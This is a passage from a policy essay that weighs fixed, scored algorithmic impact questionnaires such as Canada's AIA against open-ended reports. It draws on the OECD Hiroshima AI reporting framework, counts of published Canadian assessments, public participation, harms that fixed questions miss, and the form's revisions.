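The usual alternative to a fixed questionnaire is a report in the developer's own words, which also has problems. Selbst, who favours open-ended questions, acknowledges that any assessment leaves developers a good deal of discretion, because only the people who build a system have the knowledge needed to assess it. Selbst expects companies to use that discretion in line with their habits of avoiding liability and seeking profit, and thinks this will make it difficult, at least in the short term, to get them to consider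 social harms early.

Developers may describe risks vaguely to limit their legal exposure. If a company writes that its hiring software will probably reject more older applicants, a rejected applicant's lawyer may later quote the sentence in court. The company can avoid this by writing that it "takes fairness seriously and monitors outcomes", which isn't false but doesn't help anyone judge the risk.

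Selbst still thinks such reports are worth requiring, because even incomplete ones would give lawmakers information they now lack and might, over time, support a wider shift towards accountability in the industry. He was writing about companies and said that government agencies need a separate discussion. A Canadian department has no profits to protect, but it has backlogs and deadlines and may fear lawsuits.

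A voluntary reporting framework for organisations that develop advanced AI offers evidence about open-ended reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) designed it so that these organisations could describe how they follow the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which began in 2023. The framework opened in February 2025 with 39 questions, most of which invited long written answers.

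*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025. It also drew on 110 survey responses from people who work on AI and interviews with some of those who had designed or used the framework. The reports ranged from nine to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole organisation, one focused on particular models, and ten mixed the two approaches, so readers often couldn't compare them directly.

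Most of the answers were general and hard to verify. Organisations described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other results. Most didn't clearly separate current practices from plans. The companies that build the largest models face the most public scrutiny and have the most staff to write reports. Some of them relied heavily on links to their own published policies and said little about how those policies worked in practice.

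One would expect this pattern from companies trying to avoid liability, but Bogen and colleagues also blamed the questions. Many of them asked whether an organisation did something but not how, so a "yes" was enough even though the answer boxes were open-ended. On privacy, for instance, companies tended to reply that they had policies but gave few details of how they kept personal information out of training data.

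### From open questions to tick-boxes

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, launched in May 2026, combines checkboxes with written questions, many of them compulsory. One question about finding risks has more than a dozen checkboxes, including internal red teaming (having staff attack a system to find its weaknesses), red teaming by independent outsiders, and checks for vulnerable groups. A written question follows about how the organisation decides to release a model, including who has the authority and what evidence they need.

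The OECD's move to closed questions after receiving vague reports is consistent with Darbyshire's argument, but the OECD gave other reasons for the change. In its account of the launch, it said the new version would give organisations of all sizes, particularly small and medium-sized ones, a simpler and more structured way to report (OECD, 2026). In its press release, it said participants would provide "comparable information" on their practices (OECD, 2026). Neither document mentions understatement. Bogen and colleagues had recommended mixing structured and open questions a few months earlier. They also wanted to make reports easier to compare, to help show where organisations were starting to agree.

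The boxes solve some of the problems with the first version. A reader can now count how many organisations use outside red teams without searching through 60 pages. In a few places the form also separates plans from practice. For example, organisations that run AI agents (systems that act with some independence) can tick "not currently implemented" when asked about their controls. But the box for outside red teaming doesn't record which models the outsiders tested, for how long or with what result, so a company that hired a team for three months and one that hired a consultant for a day can both tick it.

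The OECD's lists have no points or levels, so companies can't aim for a threshold. Most ticks describe a good practice, so a company that wants to look responsible has a reason to tick too many, whereas on Canada's risk questions a cautious tick adds points and may bring more duties. Ticking too many has a similar effect to understating risk, because readers will think the company has its risks under better control than it does.

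The OECD doesn't check whether organisations' answers are true. According to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff confirm only that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. Organisations must attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and the OECD can remove them from its public list if the answers turn out to be inaccurate. In the model's terms, the chance of detection depends on outsiders, and the loss is a place on the list and some embarrassment.

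Companies can also choose not to report. By the launch of version 2.0, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, but not Anthropic, Google or Meta. Organisations can submit a report at any time, so a company missing from that list has not necessarily refused. But because reporting is voluntary, the organisations that publish reports may have less to hide than those that don't.

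Companies seem less willing to accept scoring than tick-boxes. Bogen and colleagues describe a University of Tokyo study in which researchers interviewed 11 participating organisations and then met with interested parties. The researchers' proposal to rank or score the reports drew objections. Companies might object because a score would make weak practices harder to conceal, which is what supporters of scoring hope for. They might equally object because a single number would be used to rate a chip maker, a consultancy and a phone company as if they did the same work.

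Version 2.0 could eventually provide better evidence. The OECD will use reports received by 1 September 2026 in its next review, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page. Researchers could check whether the boxes led organisations that reported in both rounds to disclose weaknesses they had left out of their earlier prose.

### Systems that nobody assesses

All these arguments apply only if the developer fills in the form. In Canada, a department saves more work by deciding that the duty doesn't apply than by understating the risk in any answer, and it makes that decision itself, at least at first. The Government of Canada's *Guide on peer review* (2024) says that departments should first confirm that a project is within the directive's scope.

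In an early example, the Department of National Defence used two AI-based hiring services in a campaign to recruit executives without completing either a privacy assessment or Canada's AIA. The *Globe and Mail*, a Canadian newspaper, reported the case in February 2021. According to its headline, which Selbst cites, the federal privacy commissioner believed the department had "skirted" the rules. According to *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* (Borthwick, 2021), a spokesperson said the department had not completed the AIA because AI didn't make the final hiring decisions.

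That explanation would be weak under the rules as the 2024 guide describes them, because they cover systems that "make or support" an administrative decision about a client. Software that helps to choose among candidates surely supports the decision, although the department might argue that a job applicant isn't a client. The quality of the questions made no difference here because nobody answered them, and the case doesn't show whether the department was evading the rules, interpreting them loosely or mistaken about them.

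McKelvey, a communications scholar at Concordia University who had taken part in consultations on the tool, told Borthwick that the case "just invites a lot of doubt" about who decides which systems get an assessment. The *Globe* had also found only one published assessment, submitted by the Treasury Board, almost two years after the directive took effect. A Treasury Board spokesperson replied that departments were responsible for publishing their own results and that more would follow.

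More assessments followed, but slowly. *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, an article in The Conversation, reported 18 in 2024, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 that August. Nearly half of the published assessments concerned systems at the immigration department. The Government of Canada's open data portal lists at least two later ones. The border agency published an assessment of its remote reporting app in November 2024, and the immigration department published one of facial recognition for passports in August 2025. That makes at least 24, and the full number may well be higher.

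This is about 6% of the 409 systems that *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found in the federal government's public register of AI, but not all of those systems should have been assessed by now. According to the paper, 86% are for internal use, and many of those have nothing to do with decisions about the public. The register also includes systems still in development, whose final assessments aren't due yet.

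The rules also left out many systems for years. The directive (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2021) covered only systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and excluded national security systems. According to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for applying American AI risk guidance in Canada, existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply. A count made after that date would be more informative, provided that someone also counted the systems that needed an assessment and didn't get one.

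### Measuring understatement

Publication counts are evidence about compliance, but not about whether the published answers are honest. Checking honesty requires a measure of risk that doesn't come from the department. If most systems were at Level I or II, departments could be understating risks, but they might also mostly automate routine work, or the form might deter them from proposing anything more dangerous.

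*Is This Not Enough?* comes closest to an outside comparison. Das and three colleagues at the University of Toronto compared the immigration department's assessment of its visa-sorting system with Reddit discussions among applicants. They found that waiting and uncertainty had serious consequences for applicants and their families, which the assessment didn't adequately capture. This suggests that the form missed some harm, but it doesn't show how large the harm was or how much of it the system caused, since people wait for visas for many reasons and those who post about it may have had worse experiences than most. It also doesn't show why the harm was missing. The department may have played it down, or the questions may not have covered it.

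A more direct test would be to have two teams, one from the department and one from outside, complete the form for the same system, with full access to the documents and staff. Neither team would see the other's answers. If the department's scores were usually lower, that would be good evidence of understatement, especially if the gap was wider on severity ratings than on facts. The comparison would also show which questions made it easiest to understate risk.

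That test would measure understatement on a scored form, but it wouldn't show whether open reports are any better. To find out, researchers could randomly assign some departments to complete the scored form and others to write an open report about similar systems. Outside assessors would list the serious harms each system could cause, then count how many the department had disclosed. Until someone runs a comparison like this, the claim that fixed scoring reduces understatement rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. That reasoning supports the claim for factual questions that somebody regularly checks, but gives it little support for other questions.

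## Does a standard score help the public take part?

Members of the public could check some of what officials leave unchecked, if they can read an assessment and act on what they find. Supporters of fixed scoring claim a standard score makes this easier, because every department answers the same questions and publishes the results in the same form.

Taking part can mean reading an assessment, commenting on it while the organisation can still respond, shaping its questions, or changing or stopping the system. Each gives people more influence than the one before, but having one doesn't guarantee the next. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a report by Data & Society, lists public access and public consultation as separate components of an impact assessment. An agency might publish every answer without asking anyone's opinion, or meet affected people in private and publish nothing.

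### Reading and comparing assessments

Canada's designers wanted outsiders to be able to compare systems. In the 2018 design note, Corriveau wrote that public results would give researchers and civil society "a standardized means to monitor and compare" the decisions that departments were automating. Public trust was part of the reason, and Corriveau cited a May 2018 Ipsos poll in which only 30% of Canadians found it acceptable for algorithms to decide who can get government support such as employment insurance.

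Uniform answers make assessments practical to compare. The Government of Canada's portal offers assessments as PDFs and as JSON files, which software can read. A researcher could load the JSON files into one table and find every department that consulted nobody outside government. If the reports were free prose, the researcher would have to read each one and guess whether a department that didn't mention consultation had done any. The impact level is even simpler, since a claimant or a journalist can understand "Level I out of IV" without reading a 20-page form.

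A system's risk level alone doesn't show how close it came to the next level, and total scores from different versions of the form aren't comparable, so it is better to compare the individual answers.

William Tao, an immigration and refugee lawyer in British Columbia, is the best-documented reader of these assessments. Kaye, who interviewed him in March 2024, reports that the assessments are his main public source of information about the software the immigration department uses to process his clients' applications. That software can influence whether people may work in Canada and whether they have to live apart from a spouse or child.

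The most revealing document in Kaye's account was a Gender-based Analysis Plus, a study of how a policy affects people of different sexes, ages, ethnic backgrounds and so on. The department published it with its assessment of a tool that sorts applications to an international youth work programme. Tao and other lawyers had asked for such studies before, with little success. This one helped them discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants. A lawyer could use that information to ask how the tool had categorised a particular client, but the raw impact score would not have helped. The episode is therefore better evidence for publishing supporting documents than for scoring. Tao is also a specialist, and Kaye's account doesn't show whether his clients could have used the documents on their own.

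Without the supporting documents, a reader may have to take the answers on trust. The analyst at Employment and Social Development Canada answered that the department had documented processes for testing its data for bias, recording how it fixed data problems and managing the risk of outdated data. The analyst also said that none of these processes was public. A claimant can learn from the form that the department has a process for testing its data for bias, but not how it works or what it found.

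People can read only the assessments that departments publish. Das and colleagues cite a count by the Starling Centre at Western University in Ontario, which found public government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools.

### Commenting before the launch

Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, Canadian departments must publish the final version of the form before the system goes into production, but they don't have to publish earlier versions. The Secretariat's instructions for the form set no comment period and no minimum gap between publication and launch, so a department could publish the form one day and launch the system the next. By then it will have chosen and built the system, and it may have signed a contract, so accepting a serious objection would be expensive.

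Comments could still influence a later version, because departments must review their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. Until then, any mistakes that an earlier comment could have prevented would continue to affect people.

At a panel discussion included in the Institute for the Future of Work's *International learnings on algorithmic impact assessments*, Deshaies, one of the officials in charge of the tool, gave the government's case for publishing results. He said that publication makes departments accountable, improves the quality of assessments, counters misinformation and creates opportunities for dialogue. These are real benefits, but an opportunity for dialogue is much weaker than a requirement that departments reply to the public.

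The framework that Reisman and colleagues proposed at AI Now in 2018 would involve the public much earlier. Before its self-assessment, an agency would disclose each system's purpose, reach, internal rules for use and timetable, and publish its definition of an automated decision system so that people could see what it had left out. People could comment while the agency could still renegotiate the contract or refuse to sign it. They would have the right to challenge both poor assessments and harmful uses of a system that the agency had failed to correct.

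The framework would apply however an agency acquired a system, because normal purchasing procedures miss some systems. Palantir gave its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council, and Seattle's police acquired a surveillance drone through a federal grant.

An agency could still use a scored questionnaire under this proposal. It could publish a draft form for comment, and uniform questions might help people find the answer they wanted to dispute. The Canadian tool is weak here because of when departments publish and what they owe people who respond, and the government could change both without changing the scoring. However, a comment period would mainly help people who know about a proposal and have the time and confidence to respond, and few employment insurance claimants are likely to follow a department's software plans.

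### Shaping the questions

The Government of Canada invites people to help develop its form on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code, so in principle anyone can suggest a change. Most claimants are unlikely to do that. The Secretariat has also consulted universities and civil society groups, but its own staff decide how many points each answer gets.

A group that persuades the Secretariat to add a question to a fixed form gains unusual influence, because every department has to answer it. The 2025 wording, for example, includes a question about whether the department has tested the system's performance for clients with a variety of disabilities. If each system had a separate contextual assessment with its own questions, a disability organisation might have to make the same request dozens of times.

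Public criticism also seems to have influenced the rules. Deshaies said that people had raised many concerns about departments using algorithms to evaluate job candidates, and that his team had recommended extending the rules to decisions affecting government employees. The 2025 wording includes recruitment, promotion and performance evaluation in its list of decisions.

Asking the same questions about every system makes the forms comparable, but it also stops people from adding a question about one particular system. Employment insurance claimants might want to know how often the model wrongly closes the files of people who held several short jobs in a year. To get that question onto the form, they would have to persuade the Secretariat to put it to every department, including one that issues fishing licences. They would probably end up with a more general question, whose answer would be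 less useful to them.

Deshaies recommended that the team completing the form include the system's operators and potential clients. This would give affected people some influence over the answers but not the questions. He described it as good practice, and a department can complete the form without including these people.

### What consultation is worth in points

Officials can fill in a form without consulting the people a system will affect. Under the Government of Canada's 2025 wording, departments have to state whether they consulted the clients the system will affect most and those it will affect adversely. They can answer "no" or "unsure" if they explain why.

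The points give departments little reason to answer "yes" to the four questions about consultation. Under the current scoring rules of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, those questions are worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points, or 13%. The other mitigation questions are worth 67 points, and a department needs only 62 to get the 15% deduction. It could therefore consult nobody, lose five points elsewhere and still get the deduction.

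| Points from other mitigation measures | Effect of consultation on the deduction |
|---|---|
| 62 to 67 | None, because the department gets the deduction anyway |
| 52 to 61 | Can secure the deduction |
| 51 or fewer | None, because even 10 more points would not be enough |

Even in the middle row, consultation lowers the impact level only for systems with raw impact scores of 44 to 49, 87 to 99 or 129 to 149. Consulting nobody doesn't add risk points either, because consultation counts only towards the mitigation score.

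A department can probably earn some of the 10 points by consulting other officials. The 2025 wording has separate questions about consulting groups inside the federal government, groups outside it, the most affected clients and the adversely affected clients, but the Secretariat's guide gives only the area's total. Under version 0.10.0, a department earned one point for consulting groups inside government and one for consulting anyone outside it. Those two points were about 4% of the 46 available for mitigation, and consultation's share has since roughly tripled.

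Increasing the points for consultation again might not help much. Even if it were worth 20 points, a department could hold one meeting with claimants, ignore what they said and tick "yes". The Secretariat could instead refuse the deduction to any department that hadn't consulted affected clients, whatever its total, and ask departments for evidence of what they changed as a result.

Guidance on peer review from the Government of Canada (2025) recommends that, where possible, departments include people from affected groups in consultations on the review of systems at Levels II to IV. A score that is too low therefore also makes departments less likely to consult the people a system affects.

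### Changing or stopping a system

When the panel's chair asked about redress, Deshaies replied that departments must give clients a way to request a review of a decision. A review can correct one person's benefit, but it doesn't change the software. If the employment insurance model regularly closed the files of people who were owed money, each would have to notice the mistake and request a review.

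Karanicolas (2019), in *To Err is Human, to Audit Divine*, called the directive's transparency rules a "game-changer" for public debate. But he also recommended a specific procedure for affected individuals and communities to complain and give feedback, including a formal way to raise concerns about biased results.

A standard score could make such a procedure more effective. Suppose a claimant could dispute the analyst's answer that the employment insurance software was not in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. If the claimant won, the software would move to Level II, and the department would have to notify claimants and arrange a peer review. Both sides would know this in advance, because the points and duties are fixed. Someone who successfully disputed a sentence in an open-ended report might only get that sentence corrected. This is probably the best argument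 that scoring itself, and not just publication, can help the public, but it depends on someone having the power to hear the complaint and change the answer.

*A relationship and not a thing* draws a similar lesson from environmental law, that how an assessment system structures the relationships between the developer, the regulator and the public matters more than what the report has to contain. The public needs a way to make demands on the regulator that judges the developer's assessment. Otherwise, the regulator's judgement tends to shift towards the developer's priorities.

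Under American environmental law, opponents of a project sue the agency that accepted the impact statement, not the company that wants to build. Suing the company would require evidence of a more direct, material harm. Opponents can argue that the statement left out effects on them, that it used inadequate methods, or that the agency should have recommended a less harmful alternative. Courts often decide these cases on whether the agency followed proper procedures, without settling the scientific dispute.

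A claimant could make the same three arguments about the employment insurance form: that it included too little about claimants who lose money, that a 90% success rate is poor evidence of accuracy, and that the department should have hired more officers instead. The claimant would need the published form to make any of these arguments, and a court or regulator with a duty to listen.

Going to court is also difficult. Federal courts in the United States generally require a concrete injury, and a breach of procedure alone may not qualify. People harmed by an algorithm may not know that an organisation used one, and challenging it takes technical expertise. The paper therefore also recommends public rights to review assessments, better access for researchers, and a role for standards bodies, where advocacy groups can influence how developers measure harm.

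A contextual assessment doesn't guarantee any of this either. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, an article about a community-based assessment in San José, Young and Kneese (2025) emphasise most how organisations respond to the evidence.

### What Canada's AI Register adds

Canada's public AI Register, which is separate from the scored questionnaire, lists systems that departments are developing or already using. Its entries have standard fields, such as a system's purpose, users, developer and data sources, but these aren't used to calculate a risk level. According to the OECD, the government compiled this early version from existing sources, including published copies of Canada's AIA, and intends to gather feedback on it.

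The register is still relevant to the claim about participation because it has the uniform public entries that are supposed to help outsiders. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das and colleagues analysed all 409 systems in the first release, from November 2025. They counted the entries in fields such as users, development status and vendors, then coded the written descriptions using a framework that covers the algorithm, the administrative process around it and the discretion of the staff who use it. One author did the initial coding and refined it with the other three. They also treated missing information as a finding, for example when an entry for a finished system didn't mention uncertainty.

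About 21% of the systems used personal information, and the entries for 24% did not cover data practices. Many entries listed gains in speed or efficiency, but few covered how staff learned to interpret a system's outputs or recognise its failures. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, for instance, flags travellers and goods as high-risk and draws on 28 banks of personal information, the most of any system in the register. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags.

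As this example suggests, a system used by government employees can still have serious effects on the public. About 86% of the systems in the register list government employees as their primary users, but that field covers the officer who uses the system, not the traveller whom the officer stops. The 86% is therefore not the share of systems that don't affect outsiders.

Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability," meaning that people can see that a system exists but learn little about who makes the decision or how to challenge it. This is a reasonable reading of the entries, but the study covered only what departments wrote. A department may train its staff thoroughly without mentioning it, and the researchers didn't test what happens when someone tries to challenge a system. They also chose not to calculate how often different coders would agree,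 so the percentages are firmer evidence than their interpretation of the descriptions.

The scored questionnaire gives people more detail than the register. The register includes what appears to be the same employment insurance software, which it describes as identifying cases where a recalculation won't change the benefit. From the published questionnaire, a claimant can also learn how officers check closed files and whom the department consulted. These details are enough to support a specific complaint, even if the questionnaire doesn't give the claimant a new place to file it.

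Neither document helps if people can't find the system they are looking for. Immigration officers have used a widely criticized tool called Chinook to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits. Das and colleagues found no system with that name in the register. The department may have listed it under another name, but an applicant who searched for "Chinook" would have no way of knowing.

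## Which harms do fixed questions miss?

Someone challenging a published assessment can dispute only its answers. If the form had no question about a harm, there is no answer to correct, and the harm has added no points to the score. This is why critics complain that fixed questions ignore "context". "Context" covers several things, and extra questions would help with some of them far more than with others.

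### Five parts of context

An assessor can test whether one part of a system's context matters by imagining a change to that part alone. If the harm would change but the answers on the form wouldn't, the form misses that part's effect. At least five parts of the context can have effects that the form misses: the sector, the people affected, the place and its institutions, the way staff use the output, and change over time.

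How reassuring an answer is can depend on the sector. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* (2022), describe Amazon's experimental software for judging job applicants. Amazon trained it on résumés received over the previous decade, most of them from men, and the software came to prefer applications with male attributes. On Canada's form, a department with similar software would answer that its own institution had collected the training data. That answer would be reassuring for a program that reads laboratory results, but an institution's hiring records reflect its past choices and may be the source of the bias.

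A question about the typical person can miss a harm to an unusual one. Bitar and colleagues warn that errors by face or emotion recognition tools in online interviews can lead to discrimination. For example, software that rates how engaged candidates look might work tolerably for most of them but fail completely for someone whose face is partly paralysed. Canada's form has questions about the impact on "individuals", and a respondent thinking of most candidates could honestly choose "moderate".

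The same mistake can also do more harm in one place than in another. The software might wrongly close the files of two employment insurance claimants. One lives in a city with a benefits office and a free legal clinic. The other lives in a remote community with no office and an unreliable phone line, where probably no one will ever notice the mistake. The department would answer "yes" to the question of whether clients can challenge a decision, and that answer would cover both claimants.

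Staff can use identical software in very different ways. Bitar and colleagues point out that automation bias, the tendency to treat a program's output as objective or neutral, can undermine the human review meant to catch errors. Suppose two departments use the same system, and in each it gets 5% of 10,000 recommendations wrong, or 500. If officers in one department catch 80% of the errors and officers in the other catch only 10%, 100 people get a wrong decision in the first and 450 in the second. Both departments would tick "partial automation", because an officer makes the final decision in each.

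Finally, a system can become harmful without anyone changing it. If Parliament changed which earnings count towards a benefit, a model trained on older claims would keep sorting files by the old pattern. Canada's form has a question about whether the algorithm will continue to learn as staff use it. A department with a fixed model would answer "no", which sounds safer, although a fixed model is the one that would go out of date.

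### Selbst's hiring example

Selbst makes the best-known case against closed questions, also using hiring as his example. He imagines the developer of a discriminatory hiring algorithm answering some of the data questions on the 2020 version of Canada's form. The developer answers "yes" to using personal information and "no" to using data from several sources.

These answers don't show whether the algorithm discriminates. One hiring model might use applicants' addresses only to check that they can legally work in the region. Another might use them to predict who will stay in the job, and so mark down everyone from a poor neighbourhood. The developers of both models would answer "yes" to the question about personal information. As Selbst points out, that answer doesn't show whether using the information made the results more or less unequal.

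The answer about data sources is just as hard to interpret without knowing why the developer chose them. A single source is more likely to be biased, but several sources usually cost more. The developer may have used one dataset because it was cheap, or because no other existed. A regulator would judge those two reasons very differently, and someone trying to build a fairer hiring model would want to know which one applied.

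Selbst also objects that the 2020 form asked what kind of service was involved, such as health, social assistance or licensing, but then asked the same questions whatever the answer. People worry about different uses of personal information in hiring, lending and medicine. Selbst concludes that a questionnaire would need a separate version for each context to cover the important issues, whereas one open question could work for all of them.

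His last objection, which would apply even to a very long form, is that officials can only write questions about problems they already know about. Suppose researchers discover a few years from now that hiring models often mark down applicants whose names a document scanner has misread. If developers had explained in their own words how they prepared the résumés, investigators could find out which systems had used scanners. Ticked boxes probably would not help them. Selbst concludes that closed questions fail completely at one of the two purposes of an impact assessment, leaving a record that lawmakers can learn from later. He accepts that they can still serve the other purpose, because a developer who reads them before starting work may think about problems earlier.

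Selbst contrasts the form with American environmental law, which requires agencies to explore and evaluate all reasonable alternatives to a project. This requirement works without a list of alternatives written in advance.

The hiring example is weaker against the current form than against the one he criticised. The Government of Canada's 2025 wording includes questions about whether the training data contains biases that could lead to discrimination, and whether the algorithm considers protected characteristics such as race or sex. It also includes a question about proxies, information that stands in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for ethnicity. A department that answered these questions carefully would have a good chance of finding the address problem.

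The objection about sectors still holds for the 2025 wording, because many follow-up questions depend on an earlier "yes" or "no" but none depends on the kind of decision. A department hiring staff gets the same questions about data as one issuing fishing licences.

The argument about unknown problems is sound, but it supports open questions less strongly than it seems to. An open account would help the investigators only if the developer had happened to mention the scanner. Developers leave out details that seem unimportant at the time, and a problem nobody knows about yet will usually involve such details. A required technical description, or an archive of the software itself, might produce a useful record more reliably than an open question.

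### Fair treatment in a harmful system

A form can also have good questions about the wrong subject. Selbst illustrates this with *A Mulching Proposal*, a satirical 2019 paper by Keyes, Hutson and Durbin. They imagine solving food shortages with an algorithm that selects elderly people for its operators to turn into a nutritious slurry. They apply several frameworks for auditing algorithms to this system and verify that it is fair, accountable and transparent.

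The joke works because the frameworks cover how the algorithm chooses people but not what happens to them afterwards. Selbst argues that an audit has the wrong scope if the auditor worries only that bias might lead the algorithm to choose the wrong elderly people. Closed questions are useful only when their author already knew what a good or bad outcome would look like.

A less gruesome system could pass the same kind of check. Suppose a benefits model wrongly closed the files of 5% of men and 5% of women. A test for bias between the two groups would find no difference, but all of those people would still lose money.

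Canada's form would do better than the frameworks in the satire because it has questions about health, rights and whether the effects are reversible. A truthful respondent would have to choose the worst answer to each. But even a Level IV rating leads to more safeguards rather than a ban.

Officials have tried to close this gap in two ways. One was to have departments justify automating a decision in the first place. Bitar and colleagues noted that the form had a question about business reasons, such as cutting costs, but didn't require a department to explain why it needed automation to meet people's needs. They proposed questions about those needs, what would happen without the system, and whether the department had considered doing the work manually. The 2025 wording includes versions of all three, which bring the form a little closer to the environmental rule about alternatives, although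 a department can answer that it considered none.

The other was to name uses that the government should rule out. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed a list of unacceptable uses. Its examples included taking police action against someone solely because of a predicted crime score, and inferring people's emotions to judge their skills without human oversight. The Government of Canada's autumn 2024 draft of the form included a question about whether a system posed the "undue risks" on that list, and another about whether the system's effectiveness outweighed its potential impacts. Neither question is in the spring 2025 wording. A ban could still work without a question on the form, but nothing on the form now requires respondents to consider whether the project should stop.

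### Impacts are substitutes for harms

Even a form that asks about the right subject records something simpler than what people go through. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes harms from impacts. Harms happen to particular people and depend on their circumstances. Impacts are the standardised categories that assessors use in place of harms so that experts, companies and regulators can discuss and act on them. Metcalf and colleagues say an assessment creates the impacts it measures, in the sense that people had to agree on what to count and how.

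Water pollution is one example. An environmental assessor estimates how much pollution a project will add to a river, compared with what would be there otherwise, but doesn't directly measure whether people downstream get sick, lose crops or stop swimming there. Connecting the pollution to these harms takes several kinds of expertise. A chemist can explain how a toxin moves through groundwater, a doctor what it does to the body, and a developmental psychologist how it affects a child's learning. Without these links, a project could meet the pollution limit and still harm people in ways the limit doesn't reflect.

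The "economic interests" question on Canada's form also stands in for a range of harms. A claimant who is wrongly denied $900 might fall behind on rent, borrow at high interest or put off buying medicine. The respondent has to reduce all of these possibilities to one of four ratings. The form asks about health separately, but a respondent who sees the software as a tool for calculating payments may not connect a late payment with a missed prescription. Metcalf and colleagues warn that an organisation can meet its formal duties in this way while its measures increasingly fail to reflect the harms people suffer.

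This objection applies to contextual assessment as well as scored questionnaires. The main example in the paper's discussion of measurement is the environmental assessment, which is open-ended. A contextual assessor also has to choose what to record, and may choose badly. But an assessor who learns about the missed prescriptions can change the categories for that system, while a respondent with a fixed form has to use the ones provided.

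Standard categories are also useful, because nobody could compare two systems, or set a rule for both, if each assessor described harm in completely different terms. Metcalf and colleagues accept that assessments need defined impacts, but they want people with different expertise, including affected communities, to help define them and keep them as close as possible to actual harms. They also insist that somebody must have the power to demand changes based on the results. Four civil servants choosing a rating for "dignity" in a meeting would provide neither that range of expertise nor that power.

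### How Canada's form has grown

Defenders of fixed questions reply that officials can add the missing questions. Officials can also make later questions depend on earlier answers, write separate sets for different sectors, leave room for written explanations, and require an analysis of how a system affects different groups. Canada has done most of these things.

| Version of the form | Risk questions | Mitigation questions | Total |
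|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, now archived | – | – | About 57 |
| 2020 version | – | – | About 60 |
| Later version | 51 | 34 | 85 |
| Current version | 65 | 41 | 106 |

The first figure comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, which dates from when the directive was still a proposal. An undated copy of the Secretariat's guide lists 48 risk and 33 mitigation questions, so the form also went through smaller changes that the table doesn't show.

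Many of the additions came from formal reviews of the directive. The third review led to an update in April 2023. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Third Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it made 12 recommendations. Several of them addressed gaps in context:

- The rules should extend to internal services, such as hiring.
- Departments had to test their data for bias, but not the model itself. The review recommended testing both.
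- The form had too little about people with disabilities, so the review recommended new questions about them.
- Departments would have to complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus whenever they developed or modified a system.

The last of these is the closest thing to a contextual study in the Canadian rules. Kaye lists geography among the factors it covers, so an analyst who looked at geography and knew something about the place could identify the remote claimant with the unreliable phone line.

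The fourth review, which began in 2024, focused on human rights, disability and the effects of errors. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed asking whether a department had tested the system for people of different ages, races and genders, and how the system would affect anyone it wrongly included or overlooked. That last question would have been useful for the employment insurance software, whose main risk was overlooking someone. The 2025 wording includes the question, with a box for explaining the rating.

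The Government of Canada's autumn 2024 draft had a list of seven groups to tick if the system would affect them, including Indigenous peoples, women, young people and seniors. Almost every public service affects women and seniors, so the ticks would have revealed little. The spring 2025 wording replaces the list with a question about whether any clients will experience the most significant negative impacts, and the department has to explain its answer even if it is "no". This is closer to what Selbst wanted, because the respondent has to think about who would suffer most from the particular system.

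The 2025 wording also includes useful follow-up questions, so answering "yes" to testing is no longer enough. A department that says it has tested the system on people with different identities must then say whether it found differences in performance. If it did, it must describe them, say whether they are justified, and state whether it has dealt with their consequences.

These changes were slow. Bitar and colleagues report that the amendments from the first review took more than 18 months to finalise, by which time the government's use of AI had changed considerably. The newspaper report about the Department of National Defence's hiring software appeared in February 2021, and the update that followed the third review came 26 months later. The directive originally called for a review every six months, but the third review recommended one every two years, partly because constant reviews left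 officials little time to help departments follow the rules. Departments also need rules stable enough to plan around. A fixed form will therefore usually be a year or two behind the problems people have already discovered.

Branching has limits too. The 2025 wording lists seven kinds of decision and two degrees of automation, and the autumn draft listed seven groups of people. Writing one specific question for every combination would take 7 × 7 × 2 = 98 questions, nearly as many as the whole current form. Each respondent would see at most a few, but officials would have to write and assign points to all of them. Even these questions would not cover the place, the institutions or how staff use the system.

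### What 38 students noticed

Adding questions is worthwhile only if they make people think of harms they would otherwise miss. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* offers some evidence that they do. Johnson and Heidari, of Carnegie Mellon University, tested three forms on 38 students in an AI ethics course, all of whom had some knowledge of machine learning.

The exercise took place on Zoom in March 2023, in a single 80-minute class. The researchers randomly assigned the students to teams of three or four, with each student playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the product's intended users. Each team assessed an imaginary video chatbot that looked like a real person. Half of the teams assessed a version that would conduct first interviews with job applicants. The other half assessed a version with no particular purpose, which let users choose what kind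 of person they wanted to talk to.

Twelve students used Canada's form, twelve used a similar one from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council, and fourteen used Microsoft's, which consists mostly of open questions and tables to fill in. Before and after the exercise, each student listed the three issues the developers most needed to address, chose the most urgent of seven values, and rated their excitement and concern about this kind of AI.

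The students noticed some harms specific to the setting before they saw any form. Those assigned to the hiring chatbot worried that applicants could cheat or use empty keywords to get a favorable result. Those assigned to the general chatbot mentioned deepfakes and false information. More of the students with the hiring product chose fairness as an urgent value, while those with the general product were much more likely to choose safety or human autonomy.

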